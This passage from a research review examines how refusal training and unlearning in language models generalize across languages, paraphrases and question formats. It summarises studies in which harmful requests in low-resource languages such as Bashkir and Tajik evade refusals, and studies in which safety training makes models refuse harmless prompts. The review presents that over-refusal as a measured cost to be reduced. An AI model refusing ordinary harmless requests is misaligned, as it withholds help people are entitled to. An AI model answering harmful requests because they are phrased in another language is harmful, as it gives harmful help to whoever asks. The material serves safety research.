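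Researchers disagree less about behavior. Both Wang and colleagues and Ivanova found that removing the English direction stops most refusals in other languages. This is compatible with weak geometric links, because the English direction could control the few refusals in Bashkir even if most harmful Bashkir prompts barely activate it. Ivanova also found that adding the English direction to the hidden states reduced the share of harmful prompts the model answered from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik. The model apparently can refuse in these languages, but harmful requests rarely trigger a refusal unless the direction is added.

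### Training in many languages

Neuwinger and colleagues tested whether safety training in many languages would carry over to others. Collecting harmful prompts in dozens of languages is difficult, partly because safety-trained models often refuse to translate them. The researchers therefore had a model replace the harmful words with labeled blanks, translate the remaining text, and fill the blanks in the new language. The same template can produce both a harmful prompt and a harmless one that looks similar. For example, the blank in "How do I get into ___ without a key?" could be filled with "my neighbor's house" or "my own house."

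The models were fine-tuned on harmful prompts paired with refusals, harmless prompts paired with answers, and ordinary instructions, and then trained with preference optimization. The safety data covered 44 languages, including English. The test used different harmful requests and included 16 languages in which the models had received none of this training. The table shows percentages before and after training.

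| Model | Harmful answers, 43 trained languages | Harmful answers, 16 held-out languages | Harmless look-alikes refused, English | Harmless look-alikes refused, other languages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 | 20.8 → 6.2 | 10.3 → 6.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 | 10.3 → 10.1 | 2.7 → 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 | 6.4 → 5.8 | 4.5 → 5.3 |

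For Apertus, suppression on the normalized measure was 0.89 in the trained languages and 0.79 in the held-out ones. The corresponding figures were 0.88 and 0.78 for Olmo, and 0.88 and 0.87 for Llama. This is the best evidence here that suppression spreads across languages, because the experimenters controlled which languages were in the safety data. But many held-out languages had close relatives in that data. Bosnian, for instance, is not a demanding test because it is very similar to Croatian and Serbian.

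About three quarters of the remaining gap between held-out and trained languages in Apertus came from two African languages, Zulu and Hausa. Harmful answers fell only from 12.4 to 9.7 percent in Zulu and from 11.1 to 6.9 percent in Hausa. Without them, the held-out languages would have averaged 1.4 percent after training, close to the 1.1 percent in the trained languages. In Yoruba, an African language that was in the training data, harmful answers fell from 26.7 to 1.2 percent. After training, Apertus also refused none of the harmless look-alikes in Hausa, so the training may have had little effect in that language.

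In Olmo, refusals of harmless prompts spread too. The rate hardly changed in English, but it rose from 0.3 to 45.1 percent in Swahili and from 0.4 to 43.6 percent in Estonian. It also rose in held-out languages, from 8.8 to 36.1 percent in Belarusian and from 0.8 to 28.7 percent in Icelandic. These rates may be too high, since human reviewers agreed only 65 percent of the time that a prompt was harmless. But the test used the same prompts before and after training, so mislabeled prompts don't explain the increase.

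With the rest of the wording fixed, requests drew harmful answers about equally often whether the blanks held generic names or names from the local culture. But of the requests that drew a harmful answer with at least one kind of name, fewer than half did so with both. A developer who tests only translated prompts would therefore miss some failures, even if the average rate looks right.

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took a more selective approach. They looked for pathways, or chains of connected neurons, that contribute to refusals in each language, and then for those that English shares with another language. To test whether the shared pathways matter, they replaced the activity of the neurons in them with its average on harmless prompts. On one set of prompts, this raised the share of harmful answers Qwen3 8B gave in languages other than English from 33 to 92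 percent. Doing the same to an equal number of random connections left the share at 32 percent. Disabling all the pathways, including the shared ones, raised it only to 83 percent, so the size of the increase doesn't simply reflect how much the pathways contribute to refusals.

Miao and colleagues then fine-tuned only the parameters in these pathways, less than 1 percent of the total, with English as the reference. The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts.

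| Language | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Chinese | 9.5% | 1.6% |
| Korean | 14.6% | 1.6% |
| Bengali | 20.3% | 4.1% |
| Swahili | 14.6% | 2.9% |

The average over the five languages fell from 12.3 to 2.3 percent, compared with 11.2 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Miao and colleagues had used prompts and refusals in each language to find that language's pathways, so none of the five is a held-out language in Neuwinger and colleagues' sense.

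The final rates can't show which method works better. Miao and colleagues report that before extra training, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 50 percent of the Bengali prompts in MultiJail and 38 percent of the Swahili ones. Neuwinger and colleagues, who also tested the model on MultiJail but used a different judge, report an average of 4 percent for Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. This gap could easily be larger than any difference between the methods. A fair comparison would use the same model, judge and held-out languages, and would also count refusals of harmless prompts.

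### What makes a language distant

Script is a poor measure of how close two languages are when predicting refusals. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, as English does, yet all three of Wang and colleagues' models refused far less in Yoruba than in Arabic or Thai. Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik all use Cyrillic, but Ivanova's model answered 25 percent of harmful prompts in Belarusian and about 90 percent in the other two.

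Language family doesn't predict how well refusals spread either. The model answered harmful prompts more often in Tajik, which is Indo-European like English, than in Bashkir, which is Turkic. In Neuwinger and colleagues' experiment, the safety data included Swahili, a relative of Zulu, but Apertus improved little in Zulu. It improved much more in Basque, which has no known living relatives. Harmful answers in Basque fell from 13.7 to 1.7 percent.

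Resource level, a rating from 0 to 5 of the computing resources available in a language, is a better predictor in Ivanova's data. The model answered 5 percent of the harmful prompts in English (level 5), 25 percent in Belarusian (level 3), 62 percent in Yoruba (level 2), and 88 percent in Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik (both level 1). The number of speakers would have given a different order, since Yoruba has about 47 million and Belarusian about 5 million. But five languages and one model are not much evidence, and the pattern fails elsewhere. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 31 percent of the Korean prompts and only 5 percent of the Irish ones, although Korean has far more digital text.

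The low Irish rate may be a sign of weak Irish rather than strong suppression. To give a harmful answer, a model must understand the request and be able to write something useful in reply, as well as fail to refuse. If $C$ is the probability that it is capable of answering and $R$ the probability that it refuses, and the two are independent, the rate of harmful answers is

$$H = C(1-R).$$

This equation has the same form as the one that fit the ants' responses to odors. Suppose that $C$ is 0.95, 0.80 and 0.20 in three languages with progressively fewer resources, and $R$ is 0.98, 0.60 and 0.10. The rates of harmful answers are then 2, 32 and 18 percent. The rate is highest in the middle language, even though the share of prompts that the model doesn't refuse keeps rising, from 2 to 40 to 90 percent.

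Two studies report very different compliance rates for Llama 3.1 8B in Yoruba, possibly because they measure compliance differently. Wang and colleagues count every response that is not a refusal and report 83 percent. Neuwinger and colleagues count only harmful answers and report 20 percent. In Korean, which the model presumably handles better, the rates are 29 and 31 percent. The prompts and judges also differed, but the close agreement in Korean suggests that many of the Yoruba responses were neither refusals nor useful to an attacker.

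Olmo 3 7B's low rate of harmful answers in Georgian also may not have come from refusals. Before the multilingual training, it gave harmful answers to 39 percent of the Korean prompts but only 6 percent of the Georgian ones. If it had been refusing the Georgian prompts, it would probably have refused some harmless look-alikes too, but it refused none. In Chinese, it gave harmful answers to 10 percent of the prompts and refused 11 percent of the look-alikes. After training, its rate of harmful answers in Amharic rose from 6 to 23 percent even though the safety data included Amharic, possibly because the training improved its Amharic without teaching it to refuse in the language.

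Poor understanding can't explain every failure. In an example from Miao and colleagues, a model correctly answers a general-knowledge question in one language, then gives an unsafe answer to a harmful request in the same language. A mistranslated prompt may also no longer ask for anything harmful, so answering it can look like a failure to refuse. Ivanova checked the Bashkir prompts using knowledge of Russian and Turkish, and acknowledges being least confident in those translations.

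Experimenters could separate these causes by having native speakers check every prompt and by testing each model on harmless prompts with the same vocabulary. If a model gives a sensible answer in Bashkir about opening the asker's own front door, it understands most of the words in a request about opening a neighbor's door. If it then explains how to break into the neighbor's house, the suppression has not spread to Bashkir.

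## Refusals that spread to harmless requests

Researchers use rewordings and translations to test whether suppression reaches far enough. They also check whether the model refuses harmless requests, such as the one about picking the lock on the asker's own front door. Such refusals, called over-refusal, show that suppression has spread too far.

Tests for unnecessary refusals usually use harmless prompts that look harmful. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest as a set of 250 harmless prompts with words or topics associated with harm, and 200 harmful prompts. Xue and colleagues describe OR-Bench as 80,000 harmless prompts in 10 categories that models commonly reject, plus a set of toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. OR-Bench also has a smaller set of hard prompts that strong models still tend to refuse. Both tests give an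 overall rate but don't record how far each prompt is from the examples a particular model was trained on.

### Current rates

In September 2026, Anthropic published over-refusal rates for five Claude models. The prompts covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, and the harmless prompts were about sensitive subjects. The API rates are for the model alone. On claude.ai, the model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety guidance.

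| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% | – | – |

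All four models available on claude.ai were safer there than on the API, but they also refused more harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, the safety gain was much larger than the increase in false refusals. Its unsafe responses fell from 5.3 to 0.5 percent, while its false refusals rose from zero to 0.3 percent. The relationship between safety and false refusals was less consistent across models. On the API, Fable 5.1 had the lowest rates of both safe responses and false refusals, but Mythos 5 was the safest of the five models and still refused only 0.03 percent of the harmless requests.

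Refusal rates this low are good for users but don't help much in measuring a gradient. If a model answers every harmless prompt in a test, the test doesn't show how similar a harmless prompt must be to a forbidden one before the model starts refusing.

The figures also exclude Anthropic's classifiers, separate programs that block risky exchanges in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, even when the model itself would answer. Anthropic expects the cybersecurity classifiers to keep blocking some harmless uses of Fable 5.1. In August it cut the biology blocks on the earlier Fable 5 by about 85 percent to reduce such errors, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

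Newer models don't always get better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. But in coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 and also refused more harmless ones. The Claude results are one version behind, since Anthropic released the 5.2 models in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

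### Harmless prompts at growing distances

Xue and colleagues come closest to measuring how over-refusal changes with distance from the training prompts. They wrote harmless prompts at increasing distances from the harmful ones used in training. They also gave GPT-4o each harmful training prompt and told it to remove the harmful content and keep the rest. If GPT-4o refused to answer the rewritten prompt, they had it rewrite the prompt again. They call the result a refusal trigger. For example, one training prompt asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office, and its trigger asks how to get documents out of an office filing cabinet legally and securely.

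GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger at three levels. Level 1 changes the wording but keeps every object, event and action. Level 2 may drop one of these, and Level 3 may drop any number. In the example, Level 2 drops the word "legally," and Level 3 is "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment."

Xue and colleagues tested two models on these prompts. They trained Llama3-Uncensored, a version of Llama 3 that refuses very little, on harmful prompts paired with ordinary refusals. They trained Llama 2, which already had safety training, on refusals that follow a few words of agreement, so that it could still refuse after starting to comply. For each model, they trained one copy on harmful prompts alone and another on both harmful prompts and harmless prompts with helpful answers. The table shows the percentage of test prompts refused. All of the test prompts are harmless,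 so an ideal model would refuse none.

| Test prompts | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, with harmless data | Llama 3, without | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, with harmless data | Llama 2, without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Triggers | 3.6 | 71.4 | 100.0 | 22.2 | 66.9 | 94.7 |
| Level 1 | 3.2 | 70.6 | 100.0 | 16.6 | 66.1 | 94.4 |
| Level 2 | 3.2 | 64.3 | 99.6 | 14.9 | 62.3 | 92.0 |
| Level 3 | 2.0 | 45.4 | 96.4 | 3.2 | 31.7 | 61.9 |

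When training included harmless data, Llama 3 refused less often at each level further from the triggers. Subtracting its refusal rates from before training barely changes this pattern, leaving increases of 67.7, 67.3, 61.1 and 43.4 percentage points from the triggers to Level 3. The subtraction matters much more for Llama 2, whose increases were 44.8, 49.5, 47.4 and 28.5 points. Its small decline from the triggers to Level 2 was already there before training, so only the drop at Level 3 remains after the subtraction.

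In both models, changing the words while keeping the content barely affected refusals. The percentages imply about 248 prompts per level, so the gap between the triggers and Level 1 in Llama 3 is two prompts. Refusals fell mainly when the rewriting removed objects and actions. But Level 3 prompts are also vaguer, and a model may be more willing to answer a vague question however far it is from the training data.

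### Why the levels give no decay constant

The levels, like those in other graded rewrites, are ordered but have no measured distances between them, so they can't determine the constant $k$ in Shepard's law. The same results fit almost any declining curve, depending on the distances chosen.

On the normalized measure, the suppression of Llama 3's helpful answers was 0.70, 0.70, 0.63 and 0.44 at the four levels. If the levels are evenly spaced, the decline gets faster at each step, which doesn't fit an exponential. But if they lie at distances of 0, 0.01, 0.11 and 0.46, all four points fall on an exponential with $k = 1$. Halving those distances makes $k$ equal to 2, and distances of 0, 0.10, 0.33 and 0.68 put the same values on a Gaussian.

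The triggers are also a poor choice for distance zero, because the model trained on the harmful prompts and each trigger is some unknown distance from the harmful prompt it came from. Measuring the full gradient would require the refusal rate for the harmful prompts too.

Elsewhere in the paper, Xue and colleagues compared hidden states in a version of Llama 2 trained on refusals alone, and found that the harmless prompts it refused were more similar to the triggers than the harmless prompts it answered. An experimenter could measure the missing distances between each rewrite and its harmful original in the same way, using hidden states from the model before refusal training.

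### How a ceiling hides a slope

Without harmless data, Llama 3 refused 96 to 100 percent of the prompts at every level. These rates resemble the flat gradient that Weisman and Palmer found in pigeons after massed extinction, but the tendency to refuse may still have differed between levels, because a very strong tendency can weaken considerably before the model answers anything.

The counts of answered prompts suggest a trend across levels that is hard to see in the refusal counts. Between Level 2 and Level 3, the number of prompts this copy answered rose from about 1 to 9 out of 249, a roughly ninefold increase. In the copy trained with harmless data, it rose from 89 to 136, which is a much larger increase in absolute terms but only about 50 percent. Nine prompts are too few for a firm conclusion.

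Llama 2's refusal rate was further from the ceiling. It fell by 33 points from the triggers to Level 3 without harmless data in training, and by 35 points with it. Training on harmful prompts alone therefore doesn't always produce a flat gradient. Llama 2 isn't a clean comparison with the pigeons either, because its earlier safety training may have included harmless requests.

### Training on close contrast examples

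If refusals spread to the harmless parts of harmful prompts, a developer can train the model to answer prompts made of those parts. Xue and colleagues did this with one copy of Llama3-Uncensored, using 248 contrast examples based on the triggers. For comparison, they trained another copy on about 22,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They also trained both copies on the harmful prompts paired with refusals.

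| Test | Before | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 close examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Harmless prompts refused** | | | |
| Grade-school math | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database code | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General conversation | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless prompts | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| OR-Bench, hard prompts | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| **Attack success rate** | | | |
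| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful prompts | 80.0% | 0% | 3.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The 248 close examples prevented nearly all refusals of math problems but also raised the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench from 1.4 to 8.0 percent. Both rates come from a search for stock refusal phrases, so a useless answer to a harmful request also counts as a successful attack if it contains none of those phrases.

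The paper's text overstates the benefit when it says that close examples bring refusals below their level before training. In the table, all five refusal rates for harmless prompts went up. In the paper's results for a second model and two other training methods, refusals fell below their starting rate only twice, from 56 to 39 percent on JailbreakBench's harmless prompts and from 5.0 to 4.4 percent in general conversation.

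The general examples may also be an unusually weak baseline. One model refused 96 percent of math problems even after training on 22,000 ordinary instructions with answers, which is strange. Qwen2.5 refused 30 percent of the same problems after the same kind of training, which is still very high. Perhaps the training gave the refusals too much weight.

A smaller experiment is better evidence that closeness matters. Xue and colleagues replaced the close examples with examples based on the Level 2 and Level 3 rewrites. Refusals in general conversation rose from 21 percent to 55 and 60 percent, while attack success on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0 percent to 3.5 and 4.2 percent. Dropping one detail from the contrast examples removed most of their benefit, even though the model had refused Level 2 prompts almost as often as the triggers. Refusing seems to have spread to these prompts more easily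 than answering spread from them.

The training method can also change how far false refusals spread. Xue and colleagues trained another copy of Llama3-Uncensored by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and a rule rewards the safe ones. With the general Alpaca examples, this copy refused 98.5 percent of OR-Bench's hard prompts, nearly as many as the fine-tuned copy, but only 6.7 percent of prompts in general conversation and none of the math problems. Its false refusals were mostly on prompts that resemble forbidden requests, while those of the fine-tuned copy spread almost everywhere. Attacks on SORRY-Bench succeeded 8.2 percent of the time after reinforcement learning and 1.4 percent after fine-tuning, but that difference in safety seems too small to explain such a large difference in spread.

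Close examples weakened safety more under reinforcement learning. They reduced refusals of OR-Bench's hard prompts from 98.5 to 57.1 percent, but attack success on SORRY-Bench tripled to 25.3 percent.

### A boundary inside one topic

Some developers need a model to refuse only some requests on a topic. López-Ávila and colleagues consider a developer who wants a model to answer factual questions about politics but refuse to write propaganda or targeted persuasion. They had Qwen3 8B write refusals to about 40,000 requests for such material, then trained the model on those refusals without any examples of harmless requests.

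After four passes through training data on political manipulation alone, the model refused 84.8 percent of requests for such manipulation, up from 9.5 percent. Unsafe responses on three tests of other kinds of harm also fell, from an average of 26.3 percent to 0.1 percent. But the model refused 74 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts, up from 2 percent, which was almost as often as it refused the manipulation requests.

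López-Ávila and colleagues also made pairs of prompts about the same political subject, one the model should refuse and one it should answer. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy, and the other tells the model to argue that the force's enforcement of the policy was malicious. Many people would consider the second prompt ordinary political opinion, so the line between the two reflects a developer's policy more than an agreed idea of harm. The table shows results on pairs the model had not trained on, after twelve training passes.

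| Training data | Prompts to refuse: refused | Harmless partners: refused | XSTest harmless prompts: refused | Other harmful prompts: unsafe responses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusals only | 95.6% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 0.2% |
| Refusals and 5,000 general harmless examples | 90.6% | 53.0% | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| The same, with 5,000 close harmless examples | 87.8% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 18.2% |

The general examples greatly reduced refusals on XSTest but only slightly reduced refusals of the harmless partners. Adding close examples cut refusals of the partners from 53.0 to 4.6 percent and left the XSTest rate unchanged. The first row uses a slightly different set of refusals and averages two runs, so the comparison between the last two rows is cleaner. In a second model, close examples also cut refusals of the harmless partners, from 82 to 29 percent.

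Adding general harmless examples to the training data removed the false refusals, but also most of the protection against other kinds of harm. The rate of unsafe responses was 26.3 percent originally, 0.2 percent after training on refusals alone, and 18.5 percent with the harmless examples included. The model trained only on refusals had apparently become more likely to refuse many kinds of requests, harmful or not. In a test with only harmful prompts, it would have seemed to understand harm.

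López-Ávila and colleagues' close examples had a local effect, which seems to conflict with Xue and colleagues' results, in which 248 close examples prevented refusals of requests as unrelated as math problems. The topics the examples covered may explain the difference. Xue and colleagues based theirs on a general collection of harmful requests, while López-Ávila and colleagues' were all about politics. Examples about politics would not teach a model that it can answer a question about killing a computer process.

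Discrimination training had a wider effect on Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons, which also pecked less at distant pitches. But the tones differed only in pitch, whereas harmless requests can resemble harmful ones in many unrelated ways. A developer may therefore need examples of harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones in each of these ways.

The model may have learned to tell the prompts in each pair apart by their grammar rather than by whether they are harmful. In the Border Force example, the harmless prompt is a question and its partner is a command to argue a position. A model could get both right by answering questions and refusing such commands. This shortcut would work on both the training and test pairs because the same program generated them. Klerings and colleagues found that grammar alone can change refusal rates. A harder test would phrase factual requests as commands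 and requests for propaganda as questions.

### How the refusal itself is worded

The responses in the training data, as well as the prompts, affect how far refusals spread. López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3 on nearly the same set of general harmless prompts, paired with either answers from an outside dataset or Qwen3's own answers. With Qwen3's own answers, refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2 to 5.2 percent in one comparison and from 25.2 to 4.4 percent in another, while unsafe responses rose modestly.

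In *Refuse without Refusal*, researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the same 256 harmful prompts and 1,024 ordinary instructions, changing only the wording of the responses to the harmful prompts. A typical refusal opens with a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gives reasons. The last two columns show how often each copy answered direct harmful requests from two collections.

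| Training response to harmful prompts | XSTest harmless prompts answered | AdvBench harmful prompts answered | MaliciousInstruct harmful prompts answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested action | 80% | 4% | 5% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 2% | 4% |
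| One of 15 varied refusals, then reasons | 55% | 2% | 2% |

Leaving out the stock refusal raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 39 to 71 percent but slightly reduced safety on one of the two collections. On four tests that included disguised harmful requests, the copy trained only on reasons answered an average of 20 percent of requests, compared with 21 percent for the copy trained on full refusals.

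The polite opening "Thank you for asking!" had nearly the same effect as the stock refusal, even though it doesn't refuse anything. The repetition seems to matter more than the meaning. When every response to a harmful prompt begins the same way, the model may learn to produce that opening whenever it sees an alarming word, and the rest of the response then follows from it. Varying the refusals helped, but less than removing them.

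The researchers also tested whether a stock refusal could become tied to a single word. They trained five copies of the model, one for each of the words *drug*, *kill*, *money*, *steal* and *shoot*. Each copy saw stock refusals only for harmful prompts containing its word, about 51 of the 256, and only reasons for the rest. They then tested each copy on 50 harmless prompts for each of the five words.

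Every copy answered fewer prompts containing its own word than the other four copies did, by an average of 11 percentage points. The gap was 16.5 points for *shoot* but only 6 for *money*, which is three prompts out of 50. Some of the effect also spread beyond the assigned word. The copy trained only on reasons answered 60 percent of the *money* prompts, but the four copies assigned a different word answered only 42 percent. The paper describes performance on the other words as comparable to that of the copy trained only on reasons, which isn't true of *money*. The experiment doesn't show why the effect spread.

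A gradient measured from the prompts alone would not show these effects. All six rows of the table used the same harmful prompts, so the prompts' distances from XSTest's questions in the original model were also the same. Yet the share of harmless questions that the copies refused or only partly answered ranged from 20 to 61 percent. Any estimate of how far refusals spread therefore applies to a particular set of prompts and responses.

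### Whether refusals show peak shift

No published study appears to have tested for peak shift in refusals, which would make refusals strongest for prompts slightly more harmful than those in training. Existing experiments don't measure how refusals change as prompts become more harmful. Xue and colleagues' rewrites are all harmless. López-Ávila and colleagues generated clear, borderline and mixed cases for the prompts to refuse, but combined them into one refusal rate. That rate fell from 90.6 to 87.8 percent when they added close harmless examples. Spence's account predicts such a fall, because inhibition from the harmless examples should also weaken refusals of similar prompts that the model should refuse. But ordinary interference between two similar kinds of training example would have the same effect, so the fall is weak evidence about where refusals peak.

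A direct test would start with a model that refuses very little, such as Llama3-Uncensored, and a series of requests that people have ranked from harmless to extremely harmful. One copy of the model would learn to refuse requests near the middle of the series and answer slightly milder ones. A second copy would learn the same refusals but would learn to answer unrelated harmless requests instead of the milder ones. The experimenter would stop training before the probabilities of refusal get too close to 1 to show a peak, then record each copy's probability of refusing each request in the series. If peak shift occurs, the first copy's probability of refusal should peak at a more harmful request than the second's.

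## Unlearning across wordings, question formats and languages

A model can refuse a question and still contain the answer. Unlearning has the stricter aim of making the model unable to supply the fact, however someone asks for it. After unlearning an author's birth year, the model should fail to give it in response to a direct question, a quiz or a question in Hindi. As with refusals, the suppression should ideally be equally strong across all these versions and drop sharply at neighboring facts that the model should keep.

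### Question formats

Developers usually train a model to unlearn knowledge using one kind of text, such as question-answer pairs. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, found that the forgetting often doesn't carry over to other ways of expressing the same knowledge, a problem they call form-dependent bias. They tested Llama 3 8B on facts about 200 well-known people in four formats: ordinary questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions, and questions whose answers the model had to spell out one character at a time.

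The table compares two of their methods. Gradient ascent trained the model to make passages about each person less probable. Rejection tuning trained it to answer questions about the person with responses such as "I don't know." Each entry is the percentage by which the probability of the correct answer fell.

| Format | Gradient ascent, facts to forget | Gradient ascent, facts to keep | Rejection tuning, facts to forget | Rejection tuning, facts to keep |
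|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary question | 42 | 8 | 58 | 48 |
| Fill in the blank | 49 | 21 | 34 | 29 |
| Multiple choice | 20 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Spelled out | 15 | 4 | 19 | 14 |

Rejection tuning mostly taught the model to refuse questions, whoever they were about, so there was little real forgetting to carry over to other formats. Its effect dropped from 58 percent on ordinary questions to 6 percent on multiple choice, but in every format it affected the facts the model was meant to keep almost as much as those it was meant to forget.

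Gradient ascent was more selective, at least on ordinary questions. Ye and colleagues suggest that it fails on the last two formats because it suppresses particular tokens. Training lowers the probability of "1947" in a passage about Stephen King, but not the probability of the letter A, which may be the label for 1947 in a multiple-choice question.

The multiple-choice figures understate the forgetting somewhat, because chance is about 25 percent if each question has four options. Gradient ascent lowered the probability from 71 to 57 percent, which is 31 percent of the distance to chance. That is still much smaller than the 49 percent fall on the fill-in-the-blank items, which tested the same facts.

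Ye and colleagues also propose a remedy that edits one layer of the model so that it treats one person's name as another's. On Llama 3, this beat the older methods in all four formats and lowered the probability of the facts the model should keep by no more than 8 percent. The drop in probability for the facts it should forget still ranged from 71 percent on ordinary questions to 25 percent on multiple choice, so the method reduces form-dependent bias but does not remove it.

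### Claims from scientific papers

Facts about famous people appear in many places in a model's training text. A claim from a single paper may appear in far fewer, so it might be easier to remove. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested this with claims from computer science papers, medical papers and retracted papers. All the papers came from a text collection used to train the OLMo models.

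The researchers generated up to eight questions for each claim and split them into two sets that asked about the same claims in different forms. They used one set for unlearning and tested the model on both. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers before and after unlearning with gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on a retain set.

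| Model and papers | Trained questions | Equivalent questions | Questions about cited papers, to keep |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OLMo, computer science | 94 → 58 | 89 → 88 | 91 → 84 |
| OLMo, medical | 79 → 36 | 66 → 61 | 71 → 74 |
| OLMo, retracted | 88 → 45 | 85 → 78 | 87 → 86 |
| Llama 3, computer science | 94 → 74 | 78 → 80 | 86 → 80 |
| Llama 3, medical | 72 → 56 | 56 → 56 | 63 → 66 |
| Llama 3, retracted | 85 → 68 | 76 → 75 | 84 → 85 |

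Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points on the trained questions and 2 points on the equivalent ones. For OLMo in computer science, accuracy fell more on the questions about cited papers, which the model was supposed to retain, than on the equivalent questions, which it was supposed to forget.

Some results don't fit the paper's description of the transfer as minimal. When OLMo unlearned from the second set of computer science questions instead, it lost 6 points on those and 16 on the first set. With the retracted papers, it lost 41 points on the second set, 33 on the first, and 19 on the questions about cited papers. Forgetting evidently spreads much more from some sets of questions than from others, and the paper doesn't explain why.

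Negative preference optimization, which treats the correct answers as examples of what not to write, lowered Llama 3's accuracy on both sets. On the medical claims, accuracy fell from 72 to 27 percent on the trained questions and from 56 to 15 percent on the equivalent ones. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, also fell from 65 to 47 percent. Since guessing gives 25 percent, the model lost over two fifths of its above-chance score. Its accuracy rose on the medical questions it was meant to retain, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the drop on MMLU.

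### Scoring the worst of many wordings

Averaging over wordings can make unlearning look better than it is, because someone who wants the forgotten fact needs only one wording that works. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on all 15 rewordings of a question. The paper tests each rewording alone and again after three unrelated questions with their answers.

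This scoring raised the measured accuracy of unlearned models by up to 43 percent. It also raised the accuracy of the original Llama 3.2 3B, which had unlearned nothing, by 31 percent. Even an intact model answers some questions correctly in one wording but not in another, so much of the increase comes from giving the model more chances. Determining how much comes from failed unlearning requires a comparison with the original model under the same scoring.

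Extra chances also help a model that is guessing. On a multiple-choice question with four options, 15 independent guesses would include a correct one 99 percent of the time. Worst-case scoring therefore suits open-ended questions with many possible answers, and Singh and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions in their dataset.

Their unlearning method trains the model to reply "No idea." It reduced worst-case accuracy on that dataset to zero while keeping the quality of the model's other responses high. Forgetting can therefore spread to every tested rewording, at least when all are open questions in one language.

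A model can answer a question correctly even when unlearning has succeeded. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, warn that tests can understate success as well as overstate it. They trained a small model on multiple-choice questions about some of the 200 fictional authors in TOFU, a standard collection of facts about them. Its accuracy also rose on questions about authors it had never been trained on, so the questions must have contained patterns that made the answers easier to guess. A fair test has to compare the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the forgotten facts.

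### A benchmark with 174 combinations of language and script

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, make that comparison across far more languages than earlier experiments. Their benchmark, the Cross-Lingual Unlearning Tensor, covers 174 combinations of language and script, and 25 types of wording for English questions. They taught the TOFU facts to three small multilingual models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B), training a separate copy of each model in each of 27 languages. For each copy, they trained a second one without the facts in the forget set.

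They call the pairing of a question language with an answer language a route. For each route, they measure residual access, the share of the learned knowledge that remains after unlearning:

$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}.$$

Here $p_{FT}$ is the average probability of the correct answer after the model has learned the facts, $p_U$ is the probability after unlearning, and $p_O$ is the probability in a model that was never trained on them. If these are 0.80, 0.35 and 0.05, residual access is 0.30 divided by 0.75, or 40 percent, and removal is the other 60 percent. Removal is the normalized measure of suppression, with the floor measured as $p_O$ instead of assumed.

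To compare methods fairly, Skow and colleagues stop each one at the same amount of forgetting in the language used for unlearning. They save the model at short intervals and choose the first copy with at least 95 percent removal in that language. When they unlearn in several languages at once, removal must average at least 95 percent across those languages and be at least 90 percent in each.

The table shows removal for three methods when the model unlearned the facts in the same language it had learned them in. SimNPO is a simplified form of negative preference optimization, and RMU disrupts the model's hidden states on the forget set.

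| Measure | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
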